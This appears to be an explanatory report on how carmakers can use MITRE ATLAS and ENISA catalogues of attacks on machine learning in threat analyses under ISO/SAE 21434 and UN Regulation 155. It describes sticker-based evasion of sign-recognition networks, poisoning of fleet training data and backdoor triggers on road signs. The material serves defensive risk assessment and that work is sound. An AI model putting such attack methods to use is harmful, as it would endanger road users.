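# Adversarial machine learning catalogues in automotive threat analysis and risk assessment

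## What is being analysed, and under which standards?

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on software that has learned its behaviour from data, and of defences against them. Automated vehicles rely on such software to work out what is on the road around them. Carmakers judge the danger using a threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA), a method for finding out how someone could attack a vehicle function, how much harm would follow and how easy the attack would be. The method comes from ISO/SAE 21434, an international standard for vehicle cybersecurity.

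An analyst carrying out a TARA on machine-learning software can draw possible attacks from published catalogues. The main ones are MITRE ATLAS, a public collection of attack techniques against AI systems kept by the American non-profit MITRE, and the reports on AI threats from ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency. Their entries are general, so turning one into a rated risk for a particular car takes several steps. The result also has to fit with two safety standards, ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, which deal mostly with unintended harm.

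### From the camera to the brakes

An automated vehicle commonly works in four successive stages: sensing, perception, planning and control. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations in Autonomous Driving Perception* (Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner, 2026) starts from this arrangement. Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) produce raw signals. Perception turns these signals into a description of the scene, such as a car 60 metres ahead, a lane that bends left and a speed limit sign reading 100. Planning uses that description to choose a path and a speed, and control converts the choice into commands to the steering, motor and brakes.

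Learned software matters most in perception, although Pavlitska and colleagues note that neural networks also appear elsewhere in the chain. A deep neural network is a program with very many adjustable values. Developers feed it labelled images and adjust the values until its outputs match the labels. They don't write a rule for what a speed-limit sign looks like, so a reviewer has no such rule to check.

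Pavlitska and colleagues work with five limitations of these networks. The networks often perform badly on scenes unlike their training data. They need a lot of computing power, which is scarce in a car. It is hard for people to follow how the networks reach an output. The networks can assign high confidence to something physically impossible, such as a pedestrian floating in mid-air. They also lack robustness, meaning that a small change to the input can produce a wrong output. Better data can often fix weaknesses that came from the data, but some weaknesses are inherent in the networks and harder to remove.

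A model-level effect is a wrong output from the network, while a vehicle-level effect is a change in how the car drives. The first does not always cause the second, because planning and control sit between them. For example, if the network misreads a sign for a single camera frame, the car's braking may not change.

### Evasion and poisoning

An evasion attack manipulates the input of a trained model so that its output is wrong. In an example from Pavlitska and colleagues, an attacker puts a specially designed sticker on a car, and the perception network of a vehicle behind it outputs an empty road. The attacker only has to put something in front of the camera and never touches the software.

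A poisoning attack corrupts the training data instead, so that the trained model misbehaves in the way the attacker wants. For example, an attacker might upload manipulated images to a training dataset so that a network trained on them gives wrong outputs in particular situations. The attacker acts before training, perhaps months before any car runs the model, and every vehicle that receives the model has the flaw.

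The running example is a car that drives itself on motorways. Its forward camera feeds a network that outputs the current speed limit and the position of the lane, and speed control uses these outputs. In Threat A, someone alters a speed-limit sign beside the motorway so that the network outputs a different limit. Threat B is poisoned training data. Cars in the carmaker's fleet send back images of unusual cases, the carmaker has them labelled, and developers use them to train the next version of the network. An attacker who inserts corrupted examples into this data can make the next version misclassify certain signs.

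The example car has Level 3 automation, on a scale from 0 (none) to 5 (full) that ISO (2022) adopts from SAE International, an engineering body. At Level 2, the system steers and controls the speed, but the driver has to watch the road. At Level 3, the system also watches the road and responds to what happens there, within a limited set of conditions called the operational design domain, which for this car means motorways. The person in the driver's seat is a "fallback-ready user", who can do other things the system allows but must be able to take over within a time suited to those activities. That person may well be looking at something else when the car passes an altered sign.

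### One outcome, three standards

Suppose the example car drives at 120 km/h through a stretch of motorway with a limit of 80 km/h. A memory fault could have corrupted the stored limit, the network could have misclassified a sign in low sun with every part working as designed, or somebody could have altered the sign. A different standard covers each cause, even though the car behaves the same way.

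The memory fault falls under *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (ISO 26262, 2018). The low-sun error falls under *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO 21448, 2022), and deliberate attacks fall under *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (ISO/SAE 21434, 2021). This division comes from a table in ISO 21448 that assigns each cause of a hazardous event to a standard. The table puts the insufficiencies of AI-based algorithms under ISO 21448 and attacks that exploit vehicle security vulnerabilities under ISO/SAE 21434.

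| Standard | Cause of the harm | What the analyst judges |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | A fault in an electrical or electronic system | Severity, exposure and controllability, which give an integrity level |
| ISO 21448 | A weakness of specification or performance, with no fault | Whether the remaining risk meets an acceptance criterion |
| ISO/SAE 21434 | A deliberate attack | Impact and attack feasibility, which give a risk value |

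These editions will eventually go out of date. In July 2024, ISO marked for revision the part of ISO 26262 that contains the risk method, and it did the same with ISO 21448 in October 2025. The British standards body lists ISO/SAE 21434 as current but under review.

### ISO 26262: faults

ISO 26262 defines functional safety as the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. The malfunction may start with a random hardware failure, such as a failed memory cell, or with a systematic one, such as a programming error. The standard assumes that the function would be safe if it worked as intended, which ISO spells out in the later ISO 21448. A neural network that runs exactly as its developers built it and still misclassifies a sign does not fit that assumption well.

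The risk method is the hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA). The analyst starts from hazards at the level of the whole vehicle, such as unintended acceleration, and combines each with a driving situation in which it could hurt someone. The combination is a hazardous event, and the analyst rates it on three factors:

- Severity is how badly the event could injure people.
- Exposure is how likely the vehicle is to be in that driving situation.
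- Controllability is how well the people involved could avoid the harm by reacting in time, possibly with outside help. ISO (2018) counts passengers and people near the vehicle among them, as well as the driver.

None of these measures how likely the fault is. Exposure rates how common the situation on the road is, so a common situation scores high even if the fault is rare.

Together the three ratings give an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), which ranges from A to D, with D the most stringent. The level determines which requirements of ISO 26262 the developers have to meet and which safety measures they have to apply. A high ASIL places stricter demands on development but does not mean that the finished car is dangerous. Hazardous events that need only ordinary quality management get the label QM, which ISO does not count as an ASIL. The HARA also produces safety goals, which are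 top-level requirements for preventing the hazards.

Automation changes these ratings, most obviously controllability. Pavlitska and colleagues assign C3, the worst controllability class, to unsafe behaviour caused by crafted inputs, because a vehicle at Level 4 or above has no driver to fall back on. The driver of a Level 3 car can take over, but needs time to do so.

### ISO 21448: insufficiencies without a fault

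ISO 21448 concerns the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF). ISO wrote it for functions that rely on complex sensors and algorithms to perceive their surroundings. Such functions can behave dangerously even when nothing is broken, and the standard's introduction specifically identifies machine learning as a case where this matters. Pavlitska and colleagues observe that neither ISO 26262 nor ISO 21448 explicitly mentions deep neural networks, although ISO 21448 does refer to machine learning and AI-based algorithms.

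A functional insufficiency is a weakness in a system's specification or performance that can lead to hazardous behaviour without a fault. One of ISO's examples is an uncommon road sign that the developers left out of the specification, so the system cannot process it properly. A sensor's limited range is an example of a performance weakness.

The weakness has no effect until a triggering condition in the driving scene activates it. ISO gives the example of an automatic emergency braking system that misidentifies a road sign on a highway as a vehicle ahead and brakes. The functional insufficiency is the system's inaccurate perception or classification, and the triggering condition is the circumstance that led to the mistake, which might be an odd viewing angle or a reflection.

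In the standard, the triggering condition then activates an insufficiency in one element, such as the perception network, which produces a poor output. That output may lead to hazardous vehicle behaviour directly, or only in combination with poor outputs from other elements. Harm follows if the car is in a situation where the behaviour can hurt someone and nobody gains control in time. The effect moves from model level to vehicle level when the poor output leads to hazardous behaviour.

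The standard excludes cybersecurity threats. It does cover foreseeable misuse, such as a driver switching on a motorway system in a city, where the system fails to react to a stop sign. But ISO's definition of misuse excludes deliberate alterations to the system and any use meant to cause harm. A road sign is not part of the car's system, so it is unclear how far these exclusions apply to threat A.

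### ISO/SAE 21434: attacks

ISO/SAE 21434 replaced the 2016 document SAE J3061. It covers the electrical and electronic systems of series-production vehicles from the first concept to decommissioning and prescribes no particular security technology. The object of analysis is the item, which ISO/SAE define as a component or set of components that implements a function at the vehicle level. They adapted this definition from ISO 26262, so security and safety analysts can work on the same item.

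In the running example, the item is sign and lane perception together with the speed control it feeds. The network alone would be a component, because outputting a number is not in itself a function of the vehicle. Pavlitska and colleagues use the term more loosely and treat the perception module itself as the item. That keeps attention on the network but makes it easier to overlook the planning and control software between a wrong output and a crash.

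ISO/SAE allow analysts to consider systems outside the vehicle, such as back-end servers, but place those systems outside the scope of the standard. Carmakers collect and label fleet images on such systems, so the poisoning in threat B starts outside the scope and takes effect inside it, in the model that the car runs.

The TARA itself has a fixed vocabulary. Unger, Arzoglou and colleagues (2023), in *Risk Assessment Graphs*, set out its steps in the following order, with damage scenarios as part of asset identification:

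1. Asset identification: the analyst lists the things of value in the item and the properties of each that need protection, namely confidentiality, integrity and availability.
2. Damage scenario: an adverse consequence for a road user when an asset loses one of those properties.
3. Threat scenario: the potential cause of that loss.
4. Impact rating: how bad the damage scenario is, on a scale of negligible, moderate, major and severe.
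5. Attack path: the set of deliberate actions that realises the threat scenario.
6. Attack feasibility: how easily an attacker could carry out the path, on a scale of very low, low, medium and high.
7. Risk value: a number from 1 to 5 that combines impact and feasibility.
8. Treatment decision: whether to avoid the risk, reduce it, share it (through insurance, for example) or accept it.

*Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (Abouelnaga and Jakobs, 2023) uses a braking example to show how the first few terms relate. The asset is the data communication for the brakes, and the property to protect is its integrity. The damage scenario is a high-speed collision after the car brakes fully for no reason. The threat scenario is that someone sends forged messages to the brake controller over the CAN bus, the network that links a car's control units.

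The analyst rates safety, financial, operational and privacy impacts separately. The safety rating has to come from ISO 26262, which formally links the two analyses. The analyst can find attack paths by working back from the threat scenario to its possible causes, often with an attack tree, or by working forward from known vulnerabilities. If a threat scenario has several attack paths, the easiest one determines its feasibility. A threat scenario can also lead to several damage scenarios, each with its own risk value.

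Feasibility is a graded judgement of how easy an attack is, and the standard permits several methods for scoring it. Unger and colleagues avoid calling it a probability because nobody can compute it as a statistic. They also reproduce the standard's example risk matrix, in which a negligible impact gives a risk value of 1, however easy the attack. A severe impact gives 2 if the feasibility is very low and 5 if it is high. Companies can replace the matrix with their own or use a formula, so two carmakers can agree on the impact and feasibility ratings and still arrive at different risk values.

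### Where threat scenarios come from

Abouelnaga and Jakobs describe the standard as giving the "WHAT, not HOW", which is particularly true of threat scenarios. An analyst can identify them by having experts from different fields discuss what could go wrong, or by following a systematic method. STRIDE, a method from software security, lists six types of threat to consider: spoofing, tampering, repudiation (falsely denying an action), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. EVITA, a vehicle security project whose method dates from 2009, starts with the attacker's motives, such as financial gain or a wish to harm the driver.

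According to *Showcasing standards and approaches for cybersecurity, safety, and privacy issues in connected and autonomous vehicles* (Czekster, 2025), carmakers follow the standards first and then choose among techniques like these. Czekster also reports that organisations are reluctant to share their threat models, mainly because they fear exposing weaknesses to attackers or competitors.

The methods also depend on what the people using them already know. Abouelnaga and Jakobs apply EVITA to a function that handles road speed limits, which is close to the running example. They list wired infrastructure, roadside units, wireless communication data and authorisation keys as assets. The attacks include replaying a speed-limit message, faking traffic conditions and exploiting configuration errors in roadside units. The car in their example also collects data through its own sensors, but the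 listed assets include neither a trained perception model nor its training data.

Analysts using EVITA or STRIDE can include an attack such as an altered road sign, which fits well enough under tampering or spoofing. But they have to think of the attack first and know enough about machine learning to describe how it works. A catalogue helps because it lists attacks that other people have already found and described. Its entries are not written for any particular car, so the analyst still has to work out which asset is at stake and what damage would follow.

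## What do MITRE ATLAS and the ENISA reports list that applies to a vehicle?

The MITRE and ENISA catalogues cover AI systems of every kind, so only a small part of each applies to a car that reads road signs. MITRE describes what attackers do, step by step, while ENISA describes what can go wrong with an AI system, whether deliberately or by accident. ENISA also wrote a report on autonomous driving with the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's science service. That report is much more relevant to the example car, though it dates from 2021.

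### How ATLAS works

According to CyberDefenders' *MITRE ATLAS*, MITRE worked with Microsoft and other contributors to start the catalogue in 2020 as the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, and relaunched it as ATLAS in 2021. It follows the layout of ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer systems.

The top level consists of tactics, which are an attacker's aims at different points in an attack, such as getting into a system or stealing data from it. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), the data file for the July 2026 release, has 16 tactics, 14 of which have a counterpart in ATT&CK. The other two are AI Model Access and AI Attack Staging. Model access ranges from full knowledge of a model's internals to access to the physical place where its data comes from. By that definition, anyone standing next to a motorway sign has some access to the example car's network. Attack staging is preparation,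 such as poisoning a model or crafting the input that will fool it.

A technique is one way of achieving a tactic, and many techniques have more specific sub-techniques. Each entry has an identifier, such as AML.T0015 for Evade AI Model, and a description with links to related entries. Its platform label gives the kinds of system concerned: Predictive AI, Generative AI, Agentic AI (systems that take actions by themselves) or Enterprise. A sign-recognition network belongs under Predictive AI.

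Case studies record particular attacks or test exercises and the techniques the attackers combined. Mitigations are defences, which MITRE links to the techniques they work against.

In September 2025, MITRE added a maturity label, which grades the evidence behind each technique. The three levels, from MITRE's *Updates* (2025), are:

- Feasible: the technique has worked in a research or academic setting.
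- Demonstrated: it has worked in a red-team exercise, where specialists play the attacker, or in a demonstration on a realistic AI-enabled system.
- Realized: a threat actor has used it in a real incident against an AI-enabled system.

MITRE labels each technique regardless of its target. It labels Evade AI Model as Realized, meaning that an attacker has fooled a model in a real attack, but the examples in the entry are malware detectors, network scanning and biometric logins. The label therefore doesn't show that anyone has done this to a car, and an analyst who uses the labels to rate attack feasibility has to allow for this.

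### What MITRE has been adding

ATLAS has more than tripled in size since its launch.

| Date | Techniques and sub-techniques | Case studies |
|---|---|---|
| June 2021 | 47 | 13 |
| September 2025 | 112 | 33 |
| Early 2026 | 140 | 42 |
| August 2026 | 170 | 57 |

The first two rows come from the release notes in MITRE (2021) and the September 2025 release notes, which introduced the maturity label. The third comes from Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* and the last from the training company EC-Council. EC-Council calls all 170 entries techniques, but the number almost certainly includes sub-techniques, because AICSR's *MITRE ATLAS* (2026), which records the May release, lists 101 techniques. EC-Council also counts 35 mitigations, up from 26 in September 2025.

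Very little of the recent growth in ATLAS concerns driving. The September 2025 release added 15 techniques and sub-techniques, all about AI agents or language models. One covers planting instructions in a chatbot's memory, and another covers using a chatbot to extract passwords from company documents. None of the 15 is labelled Predictive AI in the July 2026 file.

In *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, Cunningham and Dotter (2026) describe a project that helped add more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 case studies to ATLAS. They list expanded coverage of agents and language models among its accomplishments. They thank 16 organisations, of which five are banks and none is a carmaker.

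A carmaker that uses AI agents to sort or label its fleet images might need some of these additions for threat B, the poisoned training data. But most of the useful entries for the network in the car are old. MITRE created its entries on physical access, adversarial data, model evasion and data poisoning in May 2021, although it has revised them since.

Cunningham and Dotter also report that MITRE now publishes a new release every month, so names and groupings can change quickly. The May release had entries named Poison Training Data and Publish Poisoned Datasets. By July the first had become Training Data Poisoning, and the second was part of a broader entry on publishing poisoned AI artifacts. Cars stay on the road for years and their TARAs have to remain readable for just as long, so it makes sense for the analyst to record the ATLAS release next to each identifier.

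### The entries that fit a car

Ten entries cover most of the running example. In the table, "all AI" means MITRE lists the entry for predictive, generative and agentic systems.

| Entry | Identifier | Platform | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical Environment Access | AML.T0041 | All AI | Demonstrated |
| Physical Countermeasures | AML.T0008.003 | Enterprise | Demonstrated |
| Craft Adversarial Data | AML.T0043 | Predictive AI | Realized |
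| Evade AI Model | AML.T0015 | Predictive AI | Realized |
| Training Data Poisoning | AML.T0020 | All AI | Realized |
| AI Supply Chain Compromise: Data | AML.T0010.002 | All AI | Realized |
| Insert Backdoor Trigger | AML.T0043.004 | Predictive AI | Demonstrated |
| Denial of AI Service | AML.T0029 | All AI | Demonstrated |
| Erode AI Model Integrity | AML.T0031 | All AI | Realized |
| External Harms | AML.T0048 | All AI, Enterprise | Realized |

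#### An altered sign

Threat A, the altered speed-limit sign, needs several entries because ATLAS splits an attack into steps. The threat depends on Physical Environment Access, which covers attackers who can influence a model by reaching the place where its real-world data comes from. For the example car, that place is the whole motorway network, and the carmaker has no control over who goes there.

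MITRE's Physical Countermeasures entry covers items an attacker might bring, including adversarial patterns on stickers or T-shirts, disguises, decoys, laser pointers and light bulbs. A printed pattern targets the neural network, while a laser pointer interferes with the camera. The entry has only the Enterprise label because it belongs to a broader technique about acquiring infrastructure. Filtering ATLAS for Predictive AI therefore excludes it, although it is the only entry that mentions stickers.

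To design the sticker, the attacker turns to Craft Adversarial Data. MITRE defines adversarial data as inputs that someone has modified so that they cause the desired effect in the target model. Usually a person would still see the original content, but the definition doesn't require this. Four of its sub-techniques are ways of finding a modification that works:

- In white-box optimisation, the attacker has full access to the model and adjusts the input directly against it. This is the most effective method.
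- In black-box optimisation, the attacker can only submit inputs and look at the outputs. It takes more attempts and generally works less well.
- In black-box transfer, the attacker optimises the input on a proxy model, which is a stand-in that resembles the target, and relies on the result working on the target too.
- In manual modification, the attacker changes the input by hand, using trial and error.

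Manual modification is the only one of the four labelled Realized, while the other three are labelled Demonstrated. This suggests that the Realized label on Craft Adversarial Data as a whole may be due more to simple tampering than to mathematical optimisation.

The example car's network runs inside the vehicle, so the attacker can't send it images over the internet, but they can buy or rent the car. The ATLAS entry AI-Enabled Product or Service covers this approach of using a product to reach the model inside it. If the dashboard shows the speed limit the network has read, the attacker can try different stickers and watch the display.

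The Verify Attack entry describes how an attacker can test an attack once, even on an offline copy of the model, and later use it against many devices that run the same model. Cars with the same software version run the same model, so a sticker that works on a rented car may well work on the others.

The last step, Evade AI Model, is an attack that prevents the model from correctly identifying what is in the data. A convincing fake sign doesn't do this. If an attacker puts up a 120 sign where the limit is 80, the network correctly reads 120, as a human driver would. This attack could be just as dangerous as a sticker, but it doesn't fit the entry, so the analyst has to add it from another source, for instance as spoofing under STRIDE. The Defense Evasion tactic, which a search for "evasion" also finds, doesn't apply either, because it is about avoiding detection by security software.

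#### Poisoned fleet data

Training Data Poisoning describes threat B quite well. The attacker can add, remove or modify samples, alter labels, or manipulate the process that collects the data. In the running example, the first opportunity is when cars send back images of unusual cases, and the next is when people label those images.

According to MITRE ATLAS, a model trained on poisoned data may get worse in general, make errors on particular inputs, or contain a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that only a specific input sets off. These effects can remain in the trained model when the poisoned data is no longer accessible, so deleting the poisoned images doesn't repair cars that already run the model.

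The supply-chain entry for data is more specific about where an attacker might get in. MITRE points out that companies creating private datasets often hire outside labelling services, where an attacker can poison a dataset by changing the labels. This could happen even if the carmaker's own computers were secure. Other supply-chain entries cover software packages and models from outside sources. For example, a network that somebody else has trained could be malicious before the developers add any fleet images. MITRE also has an entry for hardware, but marks it only as Feasible.

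Insert Backdoor Trigger combines data poisoning with a physical change to a road sign. An attacker might poison the data so that the next version of the network reads any speed-limit sign with a small yellow square on it as 120, then stick a yellow square on a sign. This attack path includes both threat A's physical access and threat B's access to the data, so an analyst who considers the two threats separately could miss it. The backdoor would also be hard to find in testing, because the network behaves normally on signs without the square.

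#### Degraded models and outside harm

The entries on degradation fit a car less well. In Erode AI Model Integrity, an attacker feeds a model adversarial inputs until people lose confidence in it, and an organisation wastes time and money as a result. In a car, a less reliable network could cause an accident long before anyone loses confidence in it.

Denial of AI Service mostly concerns a flood of requests to an online service, but MITRE also mentions inputs that need large amounts of useless computation. These could matter in a vehicle, where computing power is scarce. A related entry, Spamming AI System with Chaff Data, covers inputs that increase the number of detections. MITRE is concerned that human analysts waste time checking them. In the example car, the detections go straight to speed control without a human check.

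External Harms has five sub-techniques: financial harm, reputational harm, societal harm, user harm and theft of intellectual property. None is for physical injury. An analyst could put a crash under User Harm, whose definition is fairly broad, although its examples are financial and reputational. ATLAS has no guidance on how badly people could be hurt, so the analyst has to take the safety rating from the HARA.

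#### Are there any vehicle cases?

According to CrowdStrike's *Introduction to MITRE ATLAS*, some of the documented cases involve autonomous vehicles. That introduction is a security vendor's summary, so an analyst would need the case records to find out whether an attack changed how a car drove or only a classifier's output.

PromptRiskDB, a website that republishes ATLAS entries, describes the case attached to Physical Countermeasures as a 2020 exercise in which MITRE's red team attacked a commercial face identification service to make it mistake one person for another. The exercise is good evidence that a physical object can fool a commercial model. But a similar trick might not keep working as a car approaches a sign, because the car's camera captures the sign in many frames, from changing distances and at speed. PromptRiskDB shows no mitigation linked to this entry, so the analyst gets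 no suggestion for the treatment step.

### ENISA's 2020 threat landscape

ENISA's *AI Cybersecurity Challenges* (2020) surveys threats to AI systems in general. Its introduction names autonomous vehicles as a safety-critical use. ENISA intended its list of threats as a baseline for later risk assessments in particular sectors, so adapting it to cars fits that purpose.

In the survey, ENISA first divides the life cycle of an AI system into 12 phases, starting with defining the business goal. Later phases include data ingestion, pre-processing, training, tuning, deployment and maintenance. ENISA then sorts the system's assets into six categories: data, models, actors, processes, environment and tools, and artefacts. Annexes map the assets and threats to the life-cycle phases.

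This is useful at the start of a TARA. An analyst using ENISA's categories would have noticed that Abouelnaga and Jakobs's EVITA example omits two assets, the perception model and its training data. The analyst could then have used the annexes to find the threats in each phase.

The threat taxonomy has 74 threats in eight categories:

- nefarious activity and abuse
- eavesdropping, interception and hijacking
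- physical attacks
- unintentional damage
- failures or malfunctions
- outages
- disasters
- legal threats

ENISA lists evasion and poisoning under nefarious activity and abuse. Several of its other categories involve no attacker. Its overview of AI security also includes variations in the environment, which, according to a footnote, means physical attacks as well as naturally occurring events.

A TARA covers only deliberate attacks, so an analyst can't copy in all 74 threats. Hardware faults or natural errors that the analyst rates as attacks end up in the wrong analysis or in two analyses.

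Listing accidents alongside attacks does have an advantage. Someone at the labelling contractor might mark an 80 sign as 120 because they are tired or have been bribed, and the training data and resulting network would be the same either way. A list of attacks alone would leave out the tired worker. With ENISA's list, the security analyst can pass the accidental version to the safety team, who may already have a check for it.

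ENISA also classifies threats by the security properties they affect. Under its rule for safety, a loss of integrity or availability may also compromise safety. In threat A, the network's output loses integrity because the speed limit is wrong. An attack that overloads the network causes a loss of availability. In both cases, the analyst should look for a damage scenario in which somebody gets hurt. Theft of the model is a loss of confidentiality and falls outside the rule, although a thief could use the stolen copy for white-box optimisation. An analyst can use the rule to decide when to consider safety, but not to rate severity, which depends on what the vehicle does next.

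ENISA cautions that the document doesn't necessarily represent the state of the art and that the agency may update it. It dates from December 2020, five years before MITRE's maturity labels came into regular use, so an analyst has to look elsewhere for newer incidents.

### The 2021 report on autonomous driving

*Cybersecurity Challenges in the Uptake of Artificial Intelligence in Autonomous Driving* (Dede, Naydenov and colleagues, 2021), a report by ENISA and the JRC, links driving functions to the AI techniques, sensors and software that carry them out. It concentrates on adversarial machine learning and leaves general AI security to ENISA's 2020 report. Its typical examples are paint on the road that misguides navigation and stickers on a stop sign that prevent its recognition. Both attacks work without access to the car's internal systems, and similar attacks apply to the example car,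 which reads both lanes and signs.

The report describes five attack scenarios and assesses the impact, ease of detection and cascade effect of each. The impact assessment is roughly what a TARA needs, although the analyst has to translate it into the standard's scale of negligible to severe. Ease of detection differs from attack feasibility, because an attack such as painting over a sign can be easy both to notice and to carry out. The standard has no separate rating for the cascade effect, which is the spread of an attack's consequences to other systems, but this effect could matter for threat B, where one poisoned dataset affects every car that receives the new model.

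Dede and colleagues also tested two attacks on a traffic-sign recognition model. In the first, they added a small disturbance to every pixel of a road image that contained two signs. The model had detected both correctly before the change, but afterward it detected more than 100 signs with high confidence. In the second, they put a sticker-like pattern on a "keep right" sign, and the model classified it as "priority road".

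The second attack is close to threat A because somebody could print such a pattern and stick it on a sign, though a version that works in an edited image may fail on a real road. The first attack is harder to classify. An attacker at the roadside can't change every pixel of a camera image, so this attack seems to require access to the image data between the camera and the network, and the attack path would run through the vehicle's electronics. In ATLAS, it resembles chaff data or denial of service more than a doctored sign.

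Both results are model-level effects. A planner that receives 100 signs at once might discard them all as implausible or act on one of them.

The report's summary refers to real-world cases in which attackers fooled autonomous or semi-autonomous cars, but it also describes the state of knowledge as limited to theoretical analysis and experiments in laboratories and controlled environments. Both statements can be true if the attackers were researchers testing real cars. In that case, a TARA could use them as evidence that an attack is possible, but not to estimate how often criminals attempt it.

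Some of the recommendations affect how a carmaker should run the analysis. Dede and colleagues want security checks on models and data throughout the life cycle, because new data and updates can change how a model behaves. A TARA done before the last retraining may no longer describe the network in the car. They also recommend continuous risk assessment across the supply chain and suggest complying with UN Regulation 155, a vehicle cybersecurity regulation with its own threat list. They see AI developers' lack of security expertise as a major barrier, and want automotive, machine-learning and security specialists to work in the same team.

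### Filling in a TARA from the lists

None of the three catalogues follows the steps of ISO/SAE 21434, so each supplies some of them and leaves others empty.

| TARA step | MITRE | ENISA | Dede and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assets | No separate list | Six categories, by life-cycle phase | Driving functions and their AI components |
| Damage scenario | External harms, without injury | General rule about safety | Examples from driving |
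| Threat scenario | Techniques, for any AI system | 74 threats, some accidental | Five scenarios for vehicles |
| Attack path | Techniques to combine into steps | Threats by life-cycle phase | Attacks on perception and other AI components |
| Impact rating | None | None | Impact of each scenario |
| Attack feasibility | Maturity label as partial evidence | None | Ease of detection, which is a different measure |

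An analyst could reasonably start with ENISA's assets, look in ATLAS for ways to attack them, and compare the results with the 2021 scenarios. This works fairly well for threat B, because all the early steps take place in data collection and labelling, which ENISA and MITRE both cover. The lists cover less of the attack path for threat A. They describe how a sticker can change the network's output, but not the rest of the path through planning and control, which is different in every car.

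Catalogues from the car industry start from the vehicle rather than the machine learning model. Auto-ISAC, the industry's group for sharing cyber threat information, publishes the Automotive Threat Matrix, which applies the layout of ATT&CK to vehicles. It includes moving between a car's control units and affecting the vehicle's functions, neither of which has a separate entry among the ATLAS techniques for predictive AI. The matrix is therefore a better source for analysing an attack in which someone gets into the car's electronics and changes the camera image before it reaches the neural network, but the analyst still needs ATLAS for the sticker attack.

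## Do any rules require these catalogues to be used?

UN Regulation 155, the main international law on vehicle cybersecurity, doesn't require carmakers to use MITRE ATLAS or the ENISA reports. Carmakers must work through the regulation's own threat list and consider any other relevant risk. They can use the catalogues to find those other risks, but they choose which sources to use.

A regulation binds carmakers in the countries that apply it. A standard such as ISO/SAE 21434 is voluntary, although following it can help a carmaker show an authority that it meets a regulation. Reports from public bodies, including ENISA's, are only advice.

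### What Regulation 155 demands

The current text of *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), has been in force since January 2025. Countries outside Europe, such as Japan and South Korea, also adopt UNECE's vehicle regulations. According to ENISA, the EU set start dates of July 2022 for new vehicle types and July 2024 for all new vehicles. Great Britain has applied the regulation to new types since June 2026, according to *UN R155 compliance*, a page by the security vendor VicOne.

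A carmaker needs two things from an approval authority: a certificate for the company and an approval for each type of vehicle. The certificate covers its cyber security management system, which is the set of processes it uses to deal with cyber risks, and lasts for three years at most. The carmaker has to show that it has processes for:

- identifying risks to its vehicles, including the threats in Annex 5 of the regulation
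- assessing and treating those risks
- testing the security of its vehicles
- keeping the risk assessment current
- monitoring for attacks and new vulnerabilities, and checking that existing defences still work
- managing its dependence on suppliers and service providers

These duties last from development until no vehicle of the type is left on the road. The carmaker must also report its monitoring results to the authority at least once a year.

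Dede and colleagues recommend continuous risk assessment, which relies on threat intelligence, meaning current information about attackers and their methods. Their recommendation is not binding, but a carmaker must do much of the same work to meet Regulation 155. The monthly ATLAS releases could be one source of threat intelligence.

To get a vehicle type approved, the carmaker must carry out what UNECE calls an "exhaustive risk assessment", covering the vehicle's individual elements and how they interact with each other and with outside systems. If the carmaker has left out any threat in Part A of Annex 5, the approval authority must refuse approval. The authority also tests a sample of the security measures, concentrating on the risks the carmaker rated as high. An analyst who rates threat A (the altered speed-limit sign) as low therefore makes it less likely that anyone will test for it.

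UNECE doesn't prescribe a method for the assessment. It mentions ISO/SAE 21434 only in a footnote, as an example of what an authority's staff should know about. However, VicOne describes the standard as widely used to meet the regulation, and the Vehicle Certification Agency, Britain's approval authority, says in *Cyber Security and Software Updating* that the two can be "closely mapped". A TARA is therefore a common way to meet the legal duty to assess the risks.

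ISO/SAE 21434, which is still under review, leaves the choice of method open, so a company can follow it without consulting a machine-learning catalogue.

A carmaker has to notify the authority of any change to the vehicle type that affects its technical performance with respect to cybersecurity. A retrained sign-recognition network could be such a change if stickers fool it more easily than they fooled the old version. But the carmaker would only know this by testing both versions against stickers.

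### What is on the Annex 5 list?

Part A of Annex 5 lists 30 numbered threats in seven groups, most with several examples. The groups cover back-end servers, communication channels, software updates, human mistakes, external connections, vehicle data and code, and weaknesses in design or supply. Part B lists mitigations for the vehicle, and Part C lists those for systems outside it, such as servers.

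No entry mentions machine learning or training data. Several come close to the running example:

| Entry | Threat | Listed mitigation | Fit with the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1 | Spoofing of messages by impersonation | Verify that messages are authentic and intact | Poor: a painted sign has no signature to verify |
| 16.3 | Interference with short-range wireless systems or sensors | Security controls on systems with remote access | Could cover a laser aimed at the camera |
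| 32.1 | Manipulation of hardware, or of the information a sensor collects | Prevent and detect unauthorised access | Closest to threat A |
| 1.1 and 1.2 | Insider abuse of back-end servers, or unauthorised access over the internet | Security controls on back-end systems | Threat B, if the attacker gets into the server holding the fleet images |
| 12.3 | Manipulation of software before an intact update process | Secure update procedures | Threat B, if a poisoned model counts as manipulated software |
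| 27.1 | Hardware or software engineered to enable an attack | Best practices for development | A model with a backdoor from an outside supplier |

#### Manipulated sensor input

Entry 32.1 includes "manipulation of the information collected by a sensor", which sounds like threat A, the altered sign, but UNECE's example is a physical attack on the car, using a magnet to tamper with a gearbox sensor. The mitigation is to prevent and detect unauthorised access, whereas someone who puts a sticker on a motorway sign needs no access to the car.

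The spoofing entry is no better. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155* (2023), a page on a website that tracks vehicle rules, records that UNECE amended the regulation in 2023 to improve its explanations and examples of spoofing. The examples in the current text are still satellite navigation signals and radio messages between vehicles.

A more useful measure appears in Part B next to the entry on falsified driving data, such as mileage. There, UNECE suggests that comparing data from different sources could counter attacks on sensors. The example car could check the sign against the speed limit on its digital map, although the map might not include temporary limits.

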